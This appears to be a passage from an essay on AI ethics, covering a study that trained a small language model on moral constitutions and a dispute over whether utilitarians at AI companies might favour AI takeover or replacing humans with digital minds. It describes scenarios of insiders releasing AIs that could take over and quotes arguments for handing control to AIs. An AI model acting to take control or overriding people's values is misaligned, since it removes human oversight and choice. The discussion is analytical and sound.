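We also have to be sure that an AI is moral before we trust it with drastic measures. D'Alessandro says this requires that the rules are correct, that the training has instilled them, that the AI applies them properly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. If we were 95% confident of each condition, and the four were independent, we would be only about 81% confident that all of them held.

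### Training models on moral theories

Designers also need to know whether training produces the dispositions they choose. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with four written constitutions. Three drew on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from humans.

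They began with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it on examples of better answers. To make each example, they took a harmful request, such as a question about the best time to rob a shop, and had a larger model criticise and revise the helpful answer according to one of the constitutions. They trained each version on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones.

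The original helpful model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests. All the training reduced harmful responses, and even the worst narrow version cut them by about 56 percentage points. Among the broad versions, the virtue model was the safest, the consequentialist and deontological models did about equally well, and the subordinate model was the least safe. The order changed with narrow training. The consequentialist model was the safest overall after training on harassment alone. But a narrow consequentialist model was worse than its deontological and virtue counterparts at refusing to spread misinformation, which its training had left out.

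Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks. Consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less supportive of moral rules, even when its safety examples covered a single kind of harm. Deontological training did the opposite. The subordinate models' answers were harder to interpret, partly because the broad model hedged so much.

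A model's agreement with a statement about rules is weak evidence of how it would act, and the experiment did not test whether any model would change people's values. Fulfilling the harmful requests would also be wrong under every reasonable moral theory. Still, the results suggest a risk for designers with an optimising aim. If they teach a model to leave people's values alone by showing it that this has the best consequences, the model may learn to care about the consequences and treat its refusal to change them as provisional.

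### The dispute over utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity, mainly because they would let us be replaced by digital minds that take fewer resources to please. The essay claims that many people who shape AI systems lean towards utilitarianism, and calls their influence an insider threat. It concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, but argues that some might accept a risk of it to gain an enormous amount of welfare.

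In one of the essay's scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control. Utilitarians who expect AIs to make better decisions might then release AIs that could take over. The essay says the government should stop utilitarian employees from guiding AI development once AI systems can do more of it themselves.

Some of the people the paper criticises do favour giving AIs more control. It quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. It also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though it notes that he is comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy. Shulman and Bostrom, whose work it also criticises, consider a compromise in which humans would keep a small share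 of resources.

Utilitarians can also say their theory gives them strong reasons for caution. If we handed the world to AIs that turned out to feel nothing, all future welfare might be lost, and nobody could reverse the decision. But suppose a future run by AIs would be worth 100 units of welfare if they can feel and 0 if they cannot, while a human future would be worth 30. A utilitarian who had to choose between the two would then favour the AIs if she were more than 30% confident that they can feel. If she could wait and find out more, she would have good reason to do so, but no reason to rule out handing the world to AIs.

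The essay's evidence about the companies is weaker than its evidence about the theory. It relies on employees' ties, including friendships and marriages, to effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. It also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. But people with such ties need not be utilitarians, and the 10% figure is one person's estimate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models to maximise total welfare. A published specification cannot prove what its writers privately want, but it gives outsiders a standard for criticising what the company builds.

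The essay recommends an alternative called Eigenism, on which we should care more about other people's welfare the more closely we are connected to them. This would make it harder to justify replacing our families with strangers' computers. But an AI that maximised a weighted total would still not rule out any means of raising it. If Nora's neighbours owned the pharmacy's AI and it counted her welfare at half weight, her loss from the original drug would count as 1.5 units instead of 3, and their combined gain would still count as 6.
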